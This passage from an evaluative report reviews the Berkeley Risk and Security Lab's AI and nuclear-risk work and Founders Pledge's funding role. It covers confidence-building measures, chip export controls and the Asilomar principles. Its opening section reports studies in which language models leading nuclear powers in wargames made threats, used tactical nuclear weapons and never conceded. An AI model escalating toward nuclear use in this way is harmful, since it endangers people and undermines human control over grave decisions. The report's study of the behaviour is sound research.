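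Language models have since played nuclear wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of them. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, but only one model ever deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. None made a concession, even when losing. Panda and Reddie (2026) replied in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published on the website War on the Rocks in April, that treating such games as wargames is a "category error". They argued that wargames exist to study human judgement, while games between models provide evidence only about models. They suspected that the models escalate because they learned from writing on nuclear strategy,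 which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, suggest that the goals given to players may be another cause. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and the players kept finding ways to avoid war. In the first test, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but launched nuclear attacks only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games and do not claim to have settled the matter. They propose running a few hundred more with a single model, changing only the goals and the choice of moves. The same test would be worth running on people, because SIGNAL's players are also told to compete for a win, which may account for some of the nuclear use in its games.

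## The Lab's work on AI and nuclear risk since 2022

The SIGNAL games took place before the Lab existed, so they don't show what the seed grant paid for. The Lab's own work on AI is better evidence. It includes a 2023 workshop with OpenAI, a 2024 paper on American chip controls, and a part in a series of meetings on AI and nuclear weapons that began in 2026.

### The workshop with OpenAI

In February 2023, four months after Founders Pledge presented the seed grant, the Lab and OpenAI's geopolitics team held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. People from AI companies, government, universities and think tanks discussed which confidence-building measures could keep these models from causing or worsening an international crisis. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues,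 2023), list seven:

| Measure | How it would help | Main difficulty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Officials can ask who or what caused an incident | The other side may not answer | The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Incident sharing | Others learn from failures and near misses | It is unclear what counts as an incident | Public databases, mostly of press reports, already existed in 2023 |
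| System cards | Developers publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them | AI companies already published them in 2023 |
| Watermarks and records of origin | People can tell whether AI made an image or recording | Forgers can remove watermarks | AI companies made commitments on them to the White House in 2023 |
| Joint red teaming | Testers from several organisations look for dangerous abilities in a model | Rivals have to trust each other | Several companies joined a public test at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 |
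| Tabletop exercises | Rivals learn each other's emergency procedures | Distrustful states may refuse even a simulation | The October 2026 grant includes money for some |
| Sharing datasets and tests | Developers can train models to refuse the same dangerous requests | Laws restrict the sharing of some weapons information | Companies had published some tests by 2023 |

A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If a Chinese AI system interfered with an American network, American officials could call Beijing, describe what they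 had detected and ask whether China ordered it. A denial alone would prove little, because an attacker would deny it too. But if Chinese officials found that the system had malfunctioned and shut it down, the Americans would see the interference stop and have a reason to wait.

Any of these steps can fail. For example, Beijing may not answer. In the same month as the workshop, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary about a Chinese balloon crossing the United States. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations, including that Chinese officers see openness as a disadvantage and fear being blamed for a mistake.

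A hotline cannot correct an error that nobody on either end has reported, so the people using it also need to know what their own machines have done. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian but, according to Shoker and colleagues, kept quiet because the Vincennes had the more advanced radar system.

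The proceedings leave out cyber risks, including an AI cyberattack on a command network, on the grounds that they deserved a forum of their own. That now looks like a significant gap, given the concerns the American and Chinese experts raised.

When the workshop made its recommendations, companies were already using most of the measures meant for them, or were about to, but governments were slower. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of enforcement or verification. Trump and Xi met again in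 Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

There is no sign that the workshop influenced any of this. The idea of an agreement on AI incidents was older than the workshop, and Shoker and colleagues cite a 2021 version. None of the paper's 23 named authors worked for a Chinese or Russian institution, although some participants chose to stay anonymous. The experts behind the September 2026 warning were much closer to the negotiations, because their dialogue helps inform official talks.

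The proceedings don't list a funder. OpenAI co-hosted the workshop and may have paid for some or all of it. The seed grant may have covered some of the Lab's costs, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

### Chinese AI companies and American chips

Shoker and colleagues also doubted that restricting chip exports would be enough to prevent the misuse of AI, partly because software keeps improving. Three members of the Lab developed that argument in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded with weaker chips it could still sell in China, including the H20.

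Founders Pledge lists this research among the results of its community's giving. Its review of 2024 credits the Lab with presenting, in early 2024, the "first public evidence" of how leading Chinese AI labs evade the controls. The paper's abstract makes nearly the same claim, so Founders Pledge almost certainly means this paper. The date is wrong, however, because the paper's main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released on 4 November 2024.

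Calling the work "first" is also too generous, because Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 press reports about an underground market in Nvidia chips and about two Chinese companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, that rented access to restricted chips. Their own contribution was to examine what Tencent had published about its models, including the code.

They found that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, as Tencent stated in the notes it released with the model. The H20 is slower than Nvidia's best chips but has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual version of the H100. To get the most from the H20, Tencent used a model built from many smaller specialised parts, a compact number format, and software that spreads the model across many chips. Tencent was allowed to buy H20s, so this was a clever way to work within the controls rather than evade them.

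The evidence on restricted chips is weaker. Tencent mentioned A100s in its notes for an image generator released in May 2024, after the United States had restricted them. But Chinese companies could buy A100s legally before the restrictions and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, stockpiled them. The other example is a video-game generator whose developers used eight H100s, about as many as fit in one server. Tencent had announced what looks like the same project under another name, but the later paper does not mention the company.

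Gupta and colleagues also asked whether code could reveal which chips a company had used if the company kept quiet about it. They worked by elimination:

- Tencent's training scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out those of its rival AMD.
- The scripts use a number format that Nvidia's older chips do not support.
- The script for Hunyuan-Large lets chips read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia limits to its data-centre products, so gaming cards drop out too.

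This left a few modern data-centre chips, including the A100, the H100 and the H20. The United States had restricted the A100 and H100 but still allowed the H20, so the method cannot distinguish a company that breaks the rules from one that follows them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that broad chip controls do not work and that tightening them would not help much, because Nvidia would design another chip just below the new limit and Chinese companies would stockpile chips or turn to domestic makers such as Huawei. The researchers would prefer the US government to track what Chinese developers can do, partly by training models on similarly limited hardware.

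Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Hunyuan-Large shows that the controls did not stop Tencent from building a competitive model, but not how much sooner or more cheaply Tencent could have built one with better chips. American companies can also use the same software techniques on far better hardware. The H20's success could equally support a lower threshold.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the opposite case, calling export controls a "sturdy backbone" that governments can strengthen through the chips themselves. A change to a chip's built-in software could let it check its location and shut down if someone moves it to an unauthorised place or tampers with it. That would make smuggled chips less useful, but it would not affect the weaker chips that China buys legally, which were the Lab's main example. The controls also rely on officials being able to track chips after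 a sale, notice when they pass through third countries and block rented access to them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

American policy has since moved in both directions. In 2025 the government let Nvidia sell a version of its advanced Hopper chips to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the third quarter of 2026 but has stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

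On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, a workaround similar to the rented access that Gupta and colleagues had described. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that overseas data centres supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain US licences. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the data centre belongs to an American company. For now, the government has chosen to close loopholes, which the Lab's researchers advised against.

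The paper's acknowledgements list the "Founders Pledge Fund" as a supporter, along with the National Science Foundation, the US Defense Department, the Ford Foundation and an industry programme at Berkeley's AI laboratory. But the list joins the names with "and/or", so it is unclear which of them paid for the work, or how much.

The Pentagon's place on that list is relevant to the independence Founders Pledge had hoped for. Ritwik Gupta, the paper's lead author, was also deputy director of autonomy at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in 2023, according to BISG. The paper is still blunt about American policy, but it criticises a Commerce Department programme, so it is not evidence of whether the Lab would be as blunt about the Pentagon.

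### The Asilomar conference

The Asilomar meetings are closer to the original purpose of the seed grant than the chip paper, which is about competition in AI and has little to do with nuclear weapons. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre at Middlebury in California, held a conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons at the Asilomar Conference Grounds. More than 100 people from AI companies, foreign ministries, universities and American national laboratories attended. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, gave the keynote. George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate, funded the conference, according to the Center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

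The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists Reddie as just one of four speakers on an hour-long panel about how to stop governments and others from using AI to acquire nuclear and biological weapons.

In June the organisers published *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The conference secretariat adopted the seven principles on the basis of the discussions, so they do not commit the participants, let alone any government. None of the five authors came from the Lab. The first three principles matter most for nuclear weapons:

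- AI systems must strengthen the barriers against the use of nuclear weapons and never weaken them.
- AI systems must not start, authorise or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons. People must be able to review and override their advice even when time is short, and civilian and military authorities must be able to inspect the data and logic behind it. Governments should deploy new surveillance systems and new NC3 only if they are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use.
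- The governance of AI must support strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures and better crisis communication.

Another principle calls for protection against AI-made falsehoods about nuclear weapons and against AI-assisted attacks on nuclear facilities.

The second principle goes well beyond what governments have accepted. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement still allows software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. If that software reports an attack with high confidence and a president has five minutes to decide, the president might have only nominal control.

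The principle would also be very hard to apply. There have been too few nuclear wars to measure how a warning system affects the risk of one, and even a wargame as large as SIGNAL would detect only very large effects. Under a literal reading, governments could deploy almost nothing new, not even software that makes false alarms less likely, and any government could claim to have met a looser version.

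### The October 2026 grant

The organisers wanted the conference to start a continuing "Asilomar Process". In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may be the first to notice a dangerous new ability, but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real security risk. Herzog and colleagues therefore want a permanent forum where the companies and experts can meet.

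In October 2026, the Fund listed $100,000 for "continuing the Asilomar Dialogues" on AI and nuclear risk. The plan is to hold annual dialogues, working groups in Geneva, and tabletop exercises, and to send recommendations to UN processes.

The Lab is probably a partner in this project rather than the recipient of the grant. Founders Pledge describes the dialogues as taking place "with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR", which would be an odd way to describe a grant to the Lab. Another grant from the same month is for discussions "with" the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which also seems to be a partner. The James Martin Center is the most likely recipient because it started the process, though the wording is inconclusive. Some of the money could still reach the Lab, for example to design the tabletop exercises, which it already does for American officials.

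The sum is modest for so many activities. By comparison, a single forum on unofficial diplomacy at the US National Academy of Sciences received $429,000 in 2024 with Founders Pledge's help. The Fund lists the Asilomar grant under "direct and co-funded grants", so other donors may be contributing.

It is also uncertain how much the UN can do with the recommendations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. But *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, suggests that governments might find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear weapons than on other nuclear issues. Perry World House is starting its own project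 to look for such agreements, so the Asilomar group will not be the only one doing this work.

### How much Founders Pledge can claim

AI is only part of the Lab's work. In December 2023 it ran two wargaming sessions at UNIDIR to introduce new methods of analysis to the UN. BISG also lists a workshop on nuclear arms control and projects on submarine sales, plutonium production and Chinese military politics. Some of this is ordinary defence research, only loosely connected to preventing a global catastrophe.

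Carnegie Corporation of New York has funded the Lab's Firebreaks project (in nuclear strategy, a firebreak is a barrier that keeps a conventional war from turning nuclear). In October 2025 the Lab had a project with the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Founders Pledge can fairly take credit for helping to launch the Lab and for supporting it while three Lab members wrote the chip paper. It has no evident claim to credit for the April 2026 conference or the principles, which another centre produced with another donor's money. The October 2026 grant can only contribute to later work.

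Some of the research would probably have happened without the lab's launch, because Reddie was already at Berkeley and had a track record. The seed grant more likely affected the scale of the research, by paying for staff and giving partners such as OpenAI an organisation to work with. It may also have helped to attract the later funders. If so, Founders Pledge deserves some credit for work that others paid for. But if those funders would have supported Reddie's research anyway, its share of the credit is smaller than one would infer from the $1.86 million.
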